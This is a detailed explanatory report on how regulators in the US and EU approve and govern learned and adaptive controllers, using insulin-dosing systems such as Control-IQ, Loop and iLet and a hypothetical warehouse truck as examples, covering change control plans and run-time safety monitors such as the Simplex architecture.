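The 2023 guidance recommends ISO 14971, the risk management standard for medical devices. Under this standard, manufacturers identify hazards, estimate the risks, reduce them and keep monitoring them after sale. The standard sets no acceptable level of risk, so the manufacturer has to define one and defend it. Manufacturers should first try to make the design itself safer, then add protective measures, and rely on warnings last.

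IEC 62304 covers the software lifecycle. It sorts software by the worst harm a failure could cause: no injury (class A), a non-serious injury (class B), or a serious injury or death (class C). A dosing algorithm without independent protection would be in class C, which has the strictest requirements for detailed design and verification. When makers assign the class, they assume the software will fail, because there is no agreed way to estimate the probability of failure. They therefore avoid the failure-rate calculations that make SIL claims so hard for neural networks, but they still face the difficulty of reviewing a network's weights as a detailed design.

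IEC 60601-1-10 specifically covers closed-loop controllers, and learned controllers fit it rather better. Manufacturers specify how the whole system should respond, such as how quickly glucose should settle after a meal and how far it may overshoot. They also analyse the disturbances that could upset the system and define its fallback mode. An engineer can test all of this without examining the algorithm's internals, whether the algorithm uses readable equations or a million weights.

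Manufacturers apply these standards within a quality system, for which the FDA has binding rules. Since 2 February 2026, those rules have incorporated ISO 13485, the international quality management standard for medical devices.

### Special controls for insulin dosing

Automated insulin dosing also has its own binding requirements. US law places any new type of device in class III until the FDA decides otherwise. In December 2019 the agency moved insulin-dosing software to class II after a De Novo request from Tandem Diabetes Care, the maker of Control-IQ. The FDA's *Classification of the Interoperable Automated Glycemic Controller* (2022) added the new type to the federal regulations as 21 CFR 862.1356. The decision set special controls that every later product of this type must meet. In return, the makers of those products can use the comparative 510(k) route.

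For an automated insulin controller, the FDA mainly requires clinical data that represent the intended patients and realistic use. If the controller works with several kinds of insulin, the maker needs data on each or a clinical reason for omitting any. The maker must also show that users can operate the device safely, using a human factors study, and that treatment stays safe when the controller loses contact with the sensor or pump. The controller may take readings only from a type of glucose sensor that the FDA has cleared for this role, and may command only a corresponding type of pump, unless the agency accepts an alternative. The controller must record its commands, malfunctions, alarms and lost connections. Labels must warn against use in children unless there is evidence that children can use the device safely.

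The maker must also provide a traceability analysis, but of a different kind from the one in IEC 61508. It traces each hazard to a control and shows that the control works in the final design. A maker can do this for a learned algorithm without explaining why any weight has its value. For the hazard of an overdose, for example, it can point to a dose cap and test the cap.

The regulation sets no thresholds for passing. It repeatedly uses the phrase "appropriate, as determined by FDA", which leaves reviewers to decide how much improvement is enough and how much risk is too much. The FDA listed twelve risks for this type of device, including hidden software flaws, but none concerns training data. The special controls do not mention machine learning.

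Three product families show how the agency has used this discretion. All adjust basal insulin, the steady background supply, and can give or recommend larger single doses, called boluses. Glucose levels are in milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL), and trials usually aim for a range of 70 to 180.

| | Control-IQ | Tidepool Loop and DEKA Loop | iLet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settings the user must supply | Weight, total daily insulin, personal dosing profile | Target range, basal rates, meal and correction factors, maximum doses | Weight |
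| What the software adapts by itself | Basal rate and corrections, from the settings | Basal rate, from the settings | Its own estimates of basal, correction and meal needs |
| Glucose target, mg/dL | 112.5 to 160 in normal use | User sets it between 87 and 180 | 110, 120 or 130 |
| Maximum basal rate, units per hour | 15 | User sets it | 11.5 |
| Largest automatic correction | 6 units | None without the user's confirmation | 3 units, when the sensor is working |

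### Control-IQ and the value of a trial

Control-IQ predicts glucose 30 minutes ahead from sensor readings, past insulin and user entries, and adjusts insulin delivery every five minutes. The FDA's decision memorandum, republished by the consultancy Innolitics, describes the algorithm without indicating that its dosing was learned from data. Control-IQ is therefore best understood as a conventional controller that set the pattern for later ones.

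The main trial enrolled 168 people aged 14 to 71 at seven US centres. For six months, 112 of them used Control-IQ, while 56 used a pump and glucose sensor without automatic dosing. The Control-IQ group spent 71% of the time in the target glucose range, compared with 59% for the control group, according to the report published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2019. The difference, which bench tests could not have established, amounts to nearly three hours a day.

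Nobody in either group had severe hypoglycaemia. With 56 person-years of Control-IQ use, we can be 95% confident that the rate of severe hypoglycaemia among its users is no higher than about 5 per 100 person-years. The tube that delivers insulin under the skin failed in one Control-IQ user, who then developed diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids when the body lacks insulin.

Control-IQ users had 13 reportable episodes of high glucose or ketosis, a milder build-up of the same acids, compared with 2 in a control group half the size. But when participants measured their ketones at home, the Control-IQ group recorded 14 high readings and the smaller control group recorded 15. One of the criteria for reporting an episode was that the patient had contacted a health care provider, so the difference in reported episodes may only mean that Control-IQ users called more often, perhaps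 because they were using an experimental device.

The trial also uncovered two unexpected software problems, and the investigators suspended it while they dealt with them. In one, the software wrongly stopped basal insulin and gave inappropriate corrections, and several people received too much insulin, though the memorandum reports no resulting injury. These were systematic failures in code that had already passed the checks needed to enter a trial. They give some support both to the stricter development methods a functional safety engineer might call for and to the trials a clinician might want.

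The FDA accepted labelling as a way to address one remaining risk. Control-IQ can copy the current sensor reading into its dose calculator. When glucose was above 250 mg/dL, 13% of doses calculated this way were followed by at least five low readings in a row, compared with 9% when users entered the glucose value themselves. The maker changed the instructions. Instructions are a weak form of protection under ISO 14971, but the FDA's definition of safety explicitly takes warnings into account.

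When the FDA extended Control-IQ to children aged 6 to 13 in June 2020, it required a larger postmarket study to settle uncertainty about benefits and risks in that group, according to Innolitics. In 2025, the FDA cleared a later version, Control-IQ+, along with a plan for future modifications. Innolitics' *Control-IQ+ technology* lists a further clearance in April 2026.

### Tidepool Loop, and a copy of it

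Tidepool Loop began as software that people with diabetes built for themselves and ran on their phones. It uses the settings a patient and doctor have chosen and doesn't learn new ones. According to Innolitics, the non-profit Tidepool based its application to the FDA on the Loop Observational Study, which followed users of the home-made version for up to 12 months through uploaded device data and online surveys. The FDA cleared Tidepool Loop in January 2023.

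The Loop study had no control group. Of 1,127 people who enrolled, 872 started, including 606 new users and 266 who already used Loop. According to Innolitics, average HbA1c, a measure of blood glucose over the previous two to three months, fell from 7.1% to 6.7% in six months. Time below 70 mg/dL hardly changed, going from 1.8% to 1.9%. These are good results, but people who assemble their own medical device are unusually motivated, and they started with a lower average HbA1c than participants in the Control-IQ trial, who averaged 7.6%. The FDA cleared the device but planned to order a study after it went on sale, because the agency remained unsure how Loop would perform in the wider population.

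DEKA Research and Development then rewrote Tidepool Loop in another programming language and moved it from the phone to a pump. DEKA had to show that the new version, DEKA Loop, behaved identically to the original, so that the evidence for Tidepool Loop would apply to it. The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* for DEKA Loop describes no new trial of its effect on glucose.

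DEKA tested the two programs in stages. Engineers first compared individual pieces of code, using tests that ran all of the code. They then fed both programs 25 fixed sets of inputs and compared the intermediate calculations and final doses. Next they connected each program to a simulated body for 15 scenarios, each a day long, with events such as meals, exercise and loss of the sensor signal. Finally, they ran both programs through about a million randomly generated simulated days. The programs gave equivalent results on 99.76% of those days. DEKA examined each of the roughly 2,400 other days and traced the differences to rounding, which occasionally pushed a number across a threshold.

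The 24 million hours of comparison show that DEKA copied the program correctly. They are eight times the failure-free running time needed to demonstrate SIL 2, but they don't demonstrate it, because the comparison only checks that the copy matches the original. If the original would overdose an unusual patient, the copy would too, and the comparison would count that as a success. When the FDA made its DEKA decision, the planned follow-up study of Tidepool Loop had not started because the product had not gone on sale. The FDA acknowledged that the same uncertainty applied to DEKA Loop and said it would order a study of that device as well. A second product therefore reached the market on the basis of a study of the home-made original, before the most important question about it had been answered.

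### The iLet adapts to its user

The iLet Bionic Pancreas from Beta Bionics is much closer to an adaptive controller. It needs only the user's weight to start. Three algorithms run in parallel, for basal insulin, corrections and meals, and keep adjusting to the user's needs. Instead of counting carbohydrates, users announce a meal and say whether it is their usual size, larger or smaller. Beta Bionics calls the continual adjustment "lifelong adaptive learning" in the summary that the FDA (2023) published with its clearance letter, and the FDA told the public that the algorithm learns over time.

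The machinery-oriented report TR 5469 would not allow a controller like the iLet insulin-dosing software to perform or influence a safety function. The FDA cleared the software in May 2023 through the 510(k) route, as substantially equivalent to Control-IQ, an earlier insulin-dosing controller. The maker filed a hazard analysis, cybersecurity tests, checks on logging and communication, and a study of whether people could use the system correctly. The 510(k) summary describes no simulation of the dosing algorithm. Most of the evidence for its performance came from a randomised trial.

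Investigators enrolled 440 adults and children aged 6 or over at 16 US sites and followed them for 13 weeks. They randomly assigned adults in a 2:2:1 ratio to the iLet with a standard rapid-acting insulin, the iLet with the faster insulin Fiasp, or their usual care. They assigned children in a 2:1 ratio to the iLet with standard insulin or usual care. People in the usual-care group kept their own pump or injections and wore the same model of glucose sensor as the others. The main outcome was HbA1c at the end of the trial, and the most important secondary outcome was time below 54 mg/dL, a level that indicates serious hypoglycaemia.

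The Bionic Pancreas Research Group's main comparison, published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2022, covered the 219 people who used the iLet with standard insulin and the 107 who received usual care. Average HbA1c fell from 7.9% to 7.3% with the iLet and stayed at 7.7% with usual care, an adjusted difference of 0.5 percentage points. Time with glucose below 54 mg/dL was no worse with the iLet. There were 17.7 episodes of severe hypoglycaemia per 100 person-years with the iLet and 10.8 with usual care.

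That last comparison rests on about ten episodes against three. Chance could easily explain the gap (*p* = 0.39), but the trial could not rule out a real increase, even one of two-thirds. The maker's summary concludes that the iLet was safe compared with usual care and reports two cases of ketoacidosis among its users, both related to infusion set failures. A SIL claim would need evidence that dangerous events are rare, which such a small trial cannot provide. The FDA instead asks whether a clear improvement in long-term glucose control, which reduces damage to eyes, kidneys and nerves, outweighs a risk that the trial could measure only roughly.

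The trial also did not compare the iLet with Control-IQ, although the legal claim was that the two were equivalent. The special controls partly explain this, since they required clinical data whatever the comparison device. Where the two products differed, as in their glucose targets, the maker's summary cited the clinical study as support. The evidence that the iLet works well is stronger than the evidence that it works as well as Control-IQ.

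The best argument for relying on a 13-week trial of the iLet, which never stops adapting, is that the device's method of adaptation is fixed. In *u = f(y, θ)*, the parameters *θ* change for each user, but every device uses the same rule to change them. The trial tested that rule in several hundred people, starting with little more than each person's body weight. Limits on dose and target also restrict what the rule can do, however far *θ* drifts. A network that updates millions of network weights in use is a much harder case, because an update rule that looked stable for three months could later produce almost any behavior. Even for the iLet, 13 weeks provides little evidence about puberty, pregnancy or slow changes over a decade.

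### A neural network in place of the algorithm

None of the FDA documents on Control-IQ, DEKA Loop or the iLet describes a neural network that chooses the dose. The University of Virginia group that did the research behind Control-IQ has tested one. In *Neural-Net Artificial Pancreas* (2024), Boris Kovatchev and colleagues started with a conventional algorithm that uses a model of the patient to calculate the best dose at each step. They then trained a neural network to reproduce that algorithm's outputs, and the network needed about a sixth of the computation.

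Fifteen adults staying in a hotel used the network and the original controller for 20 hours each, in random order. Their glucose was in the target range 86% of the time with the network and 87% with the original. Given identical inputs, the two controllers' recommended insulin rates differed by an average of 0.031 units per hour. No serious adverse events occurred.

The study showed that the idea is feasible, but its 300 hours of network control are very weak evidence of safety. Even if no dangerous event occurred in that time, the rule of three would rule out only rates higher than one event per 100 hours. The design is still promising because the network imitates an algorithm that engineers already understand, so a maker could compare the two over millions of simulated days, as DEKA did with its copy of Loop.

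The analogy doesn't cover disagreements between the two programs. DEKA could explain each one because both programs followed the same logic and differed only in rounding. A neural network approximates its teacher, so it will be slightly wrong almost everywhere and may be badly wrong in a few places, and these errors can't be traced to a line of code. Even if the average difference is low, the difference could be large for a small child with a faulty sensor. The maker would need to search for the worst error and show that it is harmless, or limit the dose so that the error can't do much damage.

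No treatment controller that the FDA had publicly described as a neural network appeared to be on sale in the United States by early December 2026. One may still have been on sale, because the agency's summaries often leave out how an algorithm works. Innolitics labels one insulin-dosing app for Android phones as using AI or machine learning, and lists six prospective clinical studies supporting it. The label could cover anything from a few fitted coefficients to a deep network. A trial measures what happens to patients whatever the technique, so the technique matters more for patients and conditions that the trial left out. Reviewers can reason about how an equation from physiology would behave in those cases, but they have much less basis for judging a network.

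### How European law differs

The EU's medical device law, Regulation (EU) 2017/745, also requires risks to be weighed against benefits, but it puts closed-loop treatment systems in class III, the highest. The FDA keeps insulin-dosing software in class II with special controls. The EU's class III includes therapeutic devices whose built-in diagnostic function largely determines how they manage the patient, and the Regulation lists closed-loop systems as an example. A notified body must assess a class III device before sale, and the maker normally has to carry out a clinical investigation, with exceptions for cases such as modifications to the maker's own earlier device.

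A notified body must assess a closed-loop insulin controller whether it is learned and frozen, learned and adaptive, or entirely conventional, so the truck makers' dispute over what "self-evolving" means does not affect this requirement.

The pump's class also determines how the EU's AI Act treats it. In June 2025, the EU's Medical Device Coordination Group and Artificial Intelligence Board issued joint guidance on how the Act interacts with the Medical Device Regulation. A class III controller must be assessed by a notified body, so it is high-risk under the Act if it uses a learned dosing algorithm. Its maker has to satisfy both laws, but can use one set of technical documentation and one quality system for both. From August 2028, the Act will also set explicit requirements for training data, unlike the FDA's special controls.

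In December 2025, the European Commission proposed a broader revision of medical device law that would move medical devices to Section B of the AI Act's Annex I, where the Omnibus has since put machinery. The pump's maker, like the truck's, would then depend on the Commission to write equivalent requirements into the product law.

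## How may a controller change after it has been approved?

A trial or test campaign is evidence about the version of the controller that was tested. If the insulin pump's maker retrains the dosing network a year later, the new network may do better on average and still overdose a patient whom the old one dosed safely. The old results do not apply to the new network, because retraining can alter every weight. Leaving the network unchanged also carries risk, because sensors, insulins and patients change.

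Under the usual US procedure, the maker goes back to the FDA. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains that the agency evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely unchanged. On the 510(k) route, the maker must file again before any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, or any major change in intended use. On the premarket approval (PMA) route, the maker must file a supplement for nearly any change that affects safety or effectiveness. A retrained dosing network would usually need a new submission on either route.

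### The legal basis for a change plan

In a 2019 discussion paper, the FDA proposed letting makers describe future changes in their first application, so that it could authorise those changes along with the device. In December 2022, Congress gave this idea a clear legal basis by adding section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. Under that section, a change needs no new 510(k) or PMA supplement if it is consistent with a predetermined change control plan (PCCP) that the FDA has cleared or approved. The device must stay within its intended use, and a 510(k) device must remain substantially equivalent to its predicate. The FDA may also set performance requirements, and may require labelling about the changes and notification if the device does not work as intended under the plan.

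Section 515C covers every type of device, as officials noted in the FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025), a webinar for manufacturers. The agency issued specific guidance for AI-enabled devices in December 2024 and a new version in August 2025. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) summarises the new version, which explains when a change still needs a new submission. According to *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring*, the new version keeps the same three parts for a plan: a description of modifications, a modification protocol and an impact assessment.

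A plan is optional and lists only changes that would otherwise need a new submission. The FDA authorises a plan only together with a device, so a maker who wants to add one to a pump already on sale has to submit the pump again. If the agency still finds faults in the plan, it may authorise the device once the maker withdraws the plan.

### What the plan contains

In its December 2024 guidance, the FDA asks for a small number of specific changes that the maker can verify and validate, so a promise to improve the dosing algorithm would be too vague. For each change, the description gives the reason and the performance the maker expects. It also states how often updates will occur, whether a person or software will carry them out, and whether every device will receive the same version or some will adapt to one hospital or patient.

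In the modification protocol, the maker explains how it will carry out each change. It starts with where new data will come from, how well they represent the patients, and how it will keep test data away from the developers. If the maker plans to reuse a test set, the FDA asks how it will stop developers from learning too much about that set. The protocol also covers retraining, including which parts of the model may change and what triggers it, such as a certain amount of new data or a drift in the inputs.

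For the performance evaluation, the maker fixes the study design, statistical tests and acceptance criteria in advance. It compares each new version with both the original device and the latest modified version. If a new version fails because of the change, the maker records the failure and does not release that version. The last part of the protocol is the update procedure, which covers installation, information for users and monitoring afterwards. The FDA's questions include whether users can decline an update and whether the maker can restore an earlier version.

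In the impact assessment, the manufacturer weighs the benefits and risks of each change compared with leaving the device unmodified. It also considers how the changes affect one another and what their combined effect is.

When the FDA authorises a plan, it approves a method of changing the device before anyone knows the results. The maker must still produce the evidence it would otherwise have submitted, but keeps it in its own records. It summarises the changes in its next submission, and the FDA does not intend to review their adequacy again. The maker's quality system therefore matters more than usual. The FDA must refuse a plan in a PMA application if the manufacturing does not conform to the quality rules. On the 510(k) route, it may refuse a plan for such failings only if they are substantially likely to present a serious risk to health.

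If a maker departs from the plan, the device generally becomes "adulterated" and "misbranded" in law, and the FDA can respond with seizure or an injunction. Under section 515C, a competitor that uses the device as its predicate in a 510(k) submission must compare its product with the version from before any changes made under the plan, until the FDA clears a later submission that includes those changes.

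### Which changes fit

A plan may cover retraining on new data of the same kind from the same patient population. It may also cover new inputs, such as readings from another model of sensor or, in limited cases, a new variable such as age. It may cover a subgroup of the original patients for whom the maker had too little data before. Most changes to the indications for use, meaning the conditions and patients the device is for, still need a new submission because the FDA finds them hard to assess in advance.

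One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is a bedside monitor that warns of physiological instability. The maker plans to retrain it to reduce false alarms while keeping its sensitivity within a set margin, and may release a version that achieves this. In another scenario, the retrained model turns out to predict instability before it begins. This ability falls outside the plan, which contained no method for testing predictions, so the maker can't claim it without a new submission.

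The example closest to a dosing controller is software that recommends ventilator settings for a clinician to enter. Its maker plans to retrain the model for patients with a particular condition and check the result against patient outcomes and limits on adverse events. In one scenario, the maker has to judge the new model against a different reference standard from the one in the plan, so it must file a new submission even though the plan listed the change.

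A closed-loop controller is harder to fit into a plan. A clinician can reject a bad ventilator setting, but an insulin pump acts directly on its controller's output, and stored readings can't show how a patient would have responded to a retrained network's doses. A clinical trial could show this, but makers need permission, called an investigational device exemption, for certain studies of unapproved devices, mainly those that pose a significant risk to participants. At the webinar, an FDA official said that a change needing this exemption would probably be too significant for a plan, but stressed that the answer would depend on the device. If reviewers take that view of insulin dosing, a plan could cover only changes important enough to need the FDA's permission but small enough for the maker to validate without a study that needs the exemption.

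### An invented plan for the insulin pump

The following plan and its numbers are invented. The pump's maker wants to retrain the dosing network once a year on records from new adult users, so that glucose stays in range for longer. Retraining may change only the network's weights, not its inputs, the dose caps or the low-glucose cut-off. After an engineer approves the new version, every pump receives it.

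The maker sets aside records from clinics that supplied no training data, and uses them to build 1,000 simulated patients. The old and new networks each treat all of these patients for 30 simulated days, with the same meals, exercise and sensor faults. For a harm, the new version passes only if

*d* + 1.645 × SE ≤ *L*,

where *d* is the average increase in the harm, SE is the standard error of that average, and *L* is the limit in the plan. The left-hand side is the upper end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval. For a benefit, the maker subtracts the margin and requires the result to exceed a minimum.

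| Measure | Limit in the plan | Estimate for the new version | Confidence bound | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time from 70 to 180 mg/dL, against the latest version | At least 1 percentage point more | 1.6 more | 1.3 | Pass |
| Time below 54 mg/dL, against the original | At most 0.10 points more | 0.04 more | 0.07 | Pass |
| The same, in patients under 50 kg | At most 0.20 points more | 0.18 more | 0.26 | Fail |

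The maker may not release this version because the estimate for light patients, though within the limit, is too uncertain. The same estimate would have passed with about 17 times as many simulated light patients, but the plan fixed the number of patients before anyone saw the result. Raising the limit to 0.30 would change the plan, which would generally need a new submission.

The maker can retrain and try again, but each attempt gives an unsafe network another chance to pass by luck. If that chance is 5% per attempt and the attempts are independent, an unsafe network has a 40% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts. The plan should therefore limit the number of attempts or require new test patients each time.

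Comparing each version with the original also prevents a gradual decline. If the maker compared each version only with the one before, the time patients spend with dangerously low glucose could rise by 0.10 percentage points every year. After ten years, it would have risen by one percentage point, or about 14 minutes a day, without any version failing the comparison.

Because the test before release uses simulated patients, the maker first releases a version that passes to only 500 users. Suppose these users normally have 10 episodes of severe hypoglycaemia per 100 person-years, or an average of 12.5 in three months. The plan requires the maker to restore the old version if more than 20 episodes occur in that time. Under this rule, the maker would withdraw a harmless update by chance about 2% of the time and would miss a doubling of the rate nearly one time in five. The rule is therefore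 useful as a second check but a poor substitute for a good test before release.

A real reviewer might find these limits too loose, or refuse to rely on the simulator at all.

### Automatic updates and learning in use

The FDA says it will consider plans for devices that learn in the field. Its guidance uses "continuous learning" to mean that software changes the model automatically. It suggests that makers set boundaries or "guardrails" on the range of automatic updates and discuss them with reviewers before applying. The pump's maker could, for instance, let a server retrain the network, run the tests in the plan and install the new version only if it passed. The acceptance criteria would be the same, but no engineer would look at the result before patients received it.

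Adapting the network separately to each patient would be harder to justify. A controller that makes a decision every five minutes produces 25,920 data points in 90 days, but they all come from one person and may include no serious illness or failed infusion set. The FDA asks manufacturers to explain which local conditions justify a change, but doesn't say how much evidence each local version needs.

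The iLet, an insulin controller, adapts its dosing within limits the FDA has cleared. Its maker needs no new authorisation for that adaptation, but would need a plan or a new submission to significantly change how the controller adapts. Healthcare Dive reported that all AI devices on the US market in December 2024 were "locked", meaning that their algorithms could not adapt, but this is too sweeping if AI includes controllers such as the iLet, which was already adapting its dosing then.

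### How many devices have a plan

Few makers have used a predetermined change control plan (PCCP). *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports on research by Patryk Dabek and colleagues at Washington University in St. Louis, who found that only 43 of 794 AI-enabled devices authorised by the FDA from 2023 to 2025 (5.4%) had one. The researchers called this a possible missed opportunity and said that the barriers remain unidentified. One likely reason is that a maker has to plan and defend changes it may never make, when it can always submit a change later.

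The public can't always see what the FDA agreed to. The study covered four elements of each plan: a list of modifications, a modification protocol, an impact assessment and a way of notifying users. It found the list for 90% of the plans and the protocol for 83%, but all four elements for only 72%. The missing elements may be in confidential files, which doctors and patients can't check.

At least one controller, Control-IQ+, has a plan, according to Innolitics. This is weak evidence about how the FDA would treat a learned controller, because the original Control-IQ seems to be a conventional one. Eglovitch does not say whether any of the 43 devices controls a treatment.

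The maker of Fibresolve, a diagnostic tool that helps doctors identify a lung disease, updated it under a plan that the FDA had authorised with the original. According to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, the new version had to meet the same targets for sensitivity and specificity as the original. No patient's data could appear in both the training and test sets, and the maker checked that the tool performed no worse than before for any subgroup. The maker of a dosing controller could not rely on stored data in this way.

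### Foreseen changes under the Machinery Regulation

The EU's Machinery Regulation has no equivalent of the FDA's predetermined change control plan (PCCP). For a truck that needs no notified body, nobody outside the manufacturer approves the first version of the software or any later one.

Annex III restricts what the truck may learn. The maker has to set the limits of each safety function in its risk assessment. Neither the machine nor its operators may then change settings or rules in a way that could lead to a hazardous situation, and this expressly includes the learning phase. For example, the truck could not learn to ignore a shape beside the packing station that had always been a coat on a hook, because one day the shape could be a person. Read literally, "could lead" rules out almost any change to a person detector. A more workable reading allows changes within limits that the maker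 has already tested.

The truck must also log each version of safety software uploaded after sale and keep that record for five years after the upload. After an accident, investigators could use the log to find out which weights were running. But the clause covers only uploaded software, so a detector that adjusted its own weights could change every day under the same version number.

Anyone who makes a "substantial modification" takes on the responsibilities of a manufacturer, including a new conformity assessment. The European Union defines this as a physical or digital change that the original manufacturer did not foresee or plan, and that creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk. The change must also require either added guards or protective devices that involve changing the safety control system, or extra measures for stability or mechanical strength.

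This definition suits a press with a new feeder better than a neural network. Suppose a warehouse loads another supplier's weights to improve detection in dim light, and the truck begins to miss crouching workers. The change is digital and unforeseen, and it increases the risk. But it is doubtful whether the definition covers the change, because the obvious remedy is to restore the old weights, which requires no new guard. The definition probably would cover it if the warehouse had to add a laser scanner and connect it to the braking system. The warehouse would have its duties as an employer in either case.

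An update that the maker planned is never a substantial modification, however much it affects safety. The Regulation even includes foreseen digital modifications in the machine's lifetime. It does not specify how precisely the maker has to foresee them. A PCCP needs acceptance criteria, but under the Regulation a truck maker might write that it will retrain the detector periodically and then argue that it had planned every later version.

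The maker must still ensure that each new truck sold with the updated weights meets Annex III, and keep the declaration of conformity up to date. If a notified body has certified a specimen, the maker must tell it about changes that may affect conformity and obtain additional approval. The dispute over "self-evolving behaviour" therefore affects updates as well as the first sale. On the narrow reading, a maker who developed a frozen detector in-house could retrain it for years without any outside assessor seeing the results.

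### Changes determined in advance under the AI Act

The AI Act has a similar exception with a somewhat clearer condition. Article 43(4) requires a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification to a high-risk system. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* explains that this requirement does not apply to changes that the provider defined during the initial assessment and described in the technical documentation. The pump's maker could therefore write one description of its annual retraining and use much of it for both the FDA and a European notified body once the high-risk rules apply in August 2028.

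The Act does not specify how detailed that description must be. Its concept of substantial modification also has no direct counterpart in EU medical device law, where notified bodies and quality systems govern changes. Retraining that the AI Act exempts from a new assessment might therefore still need approval as a device change. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* treats the PCCP as the most developed model for filling the gap. This seems sensible, particularly since regulators in the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom agreed joint principles for such plans in 2023.

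The rules for changing the truck's controller are less certain. The Commission must reflect some of the AI Act's requirements in the Machinery Regulation, including those on technical documentation but not Article 43. It could therefore require truck makers to describe planned changes without adopting Article 43's rule on when a changed system needs a new assessment.

### Impact analysis under IEC 61508

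Under IEC 61508, engineers carry out an impact analysis on a proposed change before they modify a safety function. They identify which hazards and parts of the design the change could affect, and therefore how far back in the lifecycle they have to go.

If the truck's maker adds images of crouching workers and retrains the detector, it can keep the hazard analysis but has to repeat the training checks, testing and validation. If it raises the truck's top speed, its engineers have to revisit the hazard analysis, even though the change alters no weights and would not appear in a log of detector versions.

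For a network, the most useful part of an impact analysis may be a list of cases on which the old and new versions disagree. Suppose the maker runs both on 300,000 test images, and the new version corrects 900 misses but introduces 150. The new version would pass under a plan that limits only average performance. But if 120 of the new misses show people kneeling beside pallets, the retraining has introduced a systematic failure that the average does not show. A competent assessor would want to see those 150 images, and a device maker could include the same check in a PCCP.

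### Could a safety function learn without limit?

Neither the FDA nor the EU permits unlimited learning after approval. A plan for such learning could not specify which changes the FDA should expect or which tests they would pass. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* likewise says that the August 2025 guidance gives no blanket permission for autonomous learning or unrestricted replacement of a model. In the EU, unlimited learning by a safety function would conflict with Annex III because some changes could create a hazard. The AI Act exempts only changes that the provider determined in advance.

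Both systems allow learning within limits, but the maker has to show that every permitted setting is safe. This is fairly easy for a single number. Suppose the truck brakes when the network's score exceeds a threshold, which the truck may adjust between 0.2 and 0.4. Raising the threshold can only make it brake less often, so a test at 0.4 shows the highest rate of missed people. An insulin setting needs tests at both ends of its range, because too much and too little insulin are both harmful. With 20 such settings, there are about a million combinations of extremes. With a million weights, there are too many combinations to test, and even if they could all be tested, the worst behaviour might lie between the extremes.

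A maker who wants the weights to keep changing would therefore have to treat the controller as a rapid series of frozen models, each of which must pass testing on its own before it takes control.

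## How are products with learned controllers approved when the network cannot be proved safe?

The maker of the warehouse truck can't prove that a neural network will detect everyone who steps in front of the truck, and few makers could run the millions of test hours that SIL 2 would need. The usual solution is to keep the network out of the safety function. The network steers and chooses the speed, while a laser scanner connected to the brake stops the truck when anything enters a zone in front of it. Only the scanner and the brake have to meet the truck's SIL 2 target. In the safety argument, the maker assumes that the network may issue a bad command at any moment, so nobody has to estimate how often it does.

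A network that cannot be proved safe can still be useful. Most manufacturing robots follow fixed programs and cannot compensate for variations in material, according to Fraunhofer IKS's *Sicherheitsarchitektur für KI-Komponenten in der Produktion* (2026). The institute developed a safety architecture for Hitachi so that industrial robots can safely use AI-based controllers.

### How a run-time monitor works

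A run-time monitor is a simpler system that checks a controller while it works and overrides it at a set limit. The best-known general design is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed at Carnegie Mellon University in the 1990s. It combines a high-performance controller that may be too complicated to verify, a fallback controller that engineers can verify, and switching logic that decides which controller runs the machine.

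Engineers first list the states the machine must never enter, such as touching a person while moving. They then calculate the safe region *R*, which contains every state from which the fallback controller can still avoid all of them. A truck moving at full speed one metre from a person is outside *R*, even though it has not hit anyone yet, because its brake can no longer stop it in time.

For a machine with a simple mathematical model, engineers can often describe *R* with a function *V*(*x*) of the state *x*. They prove that *V* never increases while the fallback is in control, and choose a limit *c* low enough that every state with *V*(*x*) ≤ *c* is harmless. If the fallback takes over inside that region, it keeps the machine there.

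While the machine is running, the monitor repeats the same cycle many times a second:

1. The sensors measure the machine's state, and the network proposes a command.
2. The switching logic calculates the worst state that the machine could reach before the next check if it carried out the command.
3. If that state is inside *R*, the command goes through. Otherwise the fallback takes over.
4. The network regains control only when the state is well inside *R*, which prevents rapid switching back and forth.

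If the machine starts inside *R*, every accepted command keeps it there, and if a command is rejected, the fallback takes over while the machine can still recover. The argument depends on the sensors, the model of the machine, the switching logic and the fallback, but not on the network's weights, so the maker can retrain the network without repeating the proof. In principle, the argument also covers an adaptive controller, although TR 5469 would still exclude one that can indirectly affect a safety function.

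Myklebust and colleagues present a related design, adapted from TR 5469, in which a supervisor compares the network's outputs with a safe domain. It can restrict an output, for example by capping the speed, or switch to a backup that does little more than bring the machine to a safe state. The supervisor may be a person, a conventional program or another AI system. Using another AI weakens the safety argument, because someone must then verify that system too. The researchers prefer a human supervisor, helped by a separate monitor that checks for drifting inputs and declining performance. A person can supervise in this way over days or weeks, but could not take over a braking decision within half a second.

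### The truck and its laser scanner

All the numbers in this example are invented. The truck travels at speed *v*, and its brake slows it at a rate *a* of 1 metre per second every second. A time *τ* of 0.4 seconds passes between a person entering the scanner's field and the brake taking hold. The maker adds a margin *m* of 0.2 metres for measurement error. For a person who is standing still, the scanner must trigger the brake at a distance of

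*D* = *vτ* + *v*²/(2*a*) + *m*.

If the person is walking towards the truck, the maker has to add the distance that the person covers before the truck stops.

| Truck speed | Travel before braking | Braking distance | Trigger distance, person standing still | Trigger distance, person approaching at 1.6 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 m/s | 0.4 m | 0.5 m | 1.1 m | 3.3 m |
| 1.5 m/s | 0.6 m | 1.1 m | 1.9 m | 5.0 m |
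| 2.0 m/s | 0.8 m | 2.0 m | 3.0 m | 6.8 m |

In Simplex terms, the brake is the fallback controller, and *R* contains every combination of speed and distance at which the truck can still stop in time. The switching logic only compares a measured distance with *D*, so an engineer can review it line by line and test it at the threshold. A good network still improves the truck's output. If the network slows the truck to 1 metre per second near a packing station, the truck can come within 1.1 metres of someone standing in its path before the scanner intervenes. At 2 metres per second, the scanner intervenes at 3 metres.

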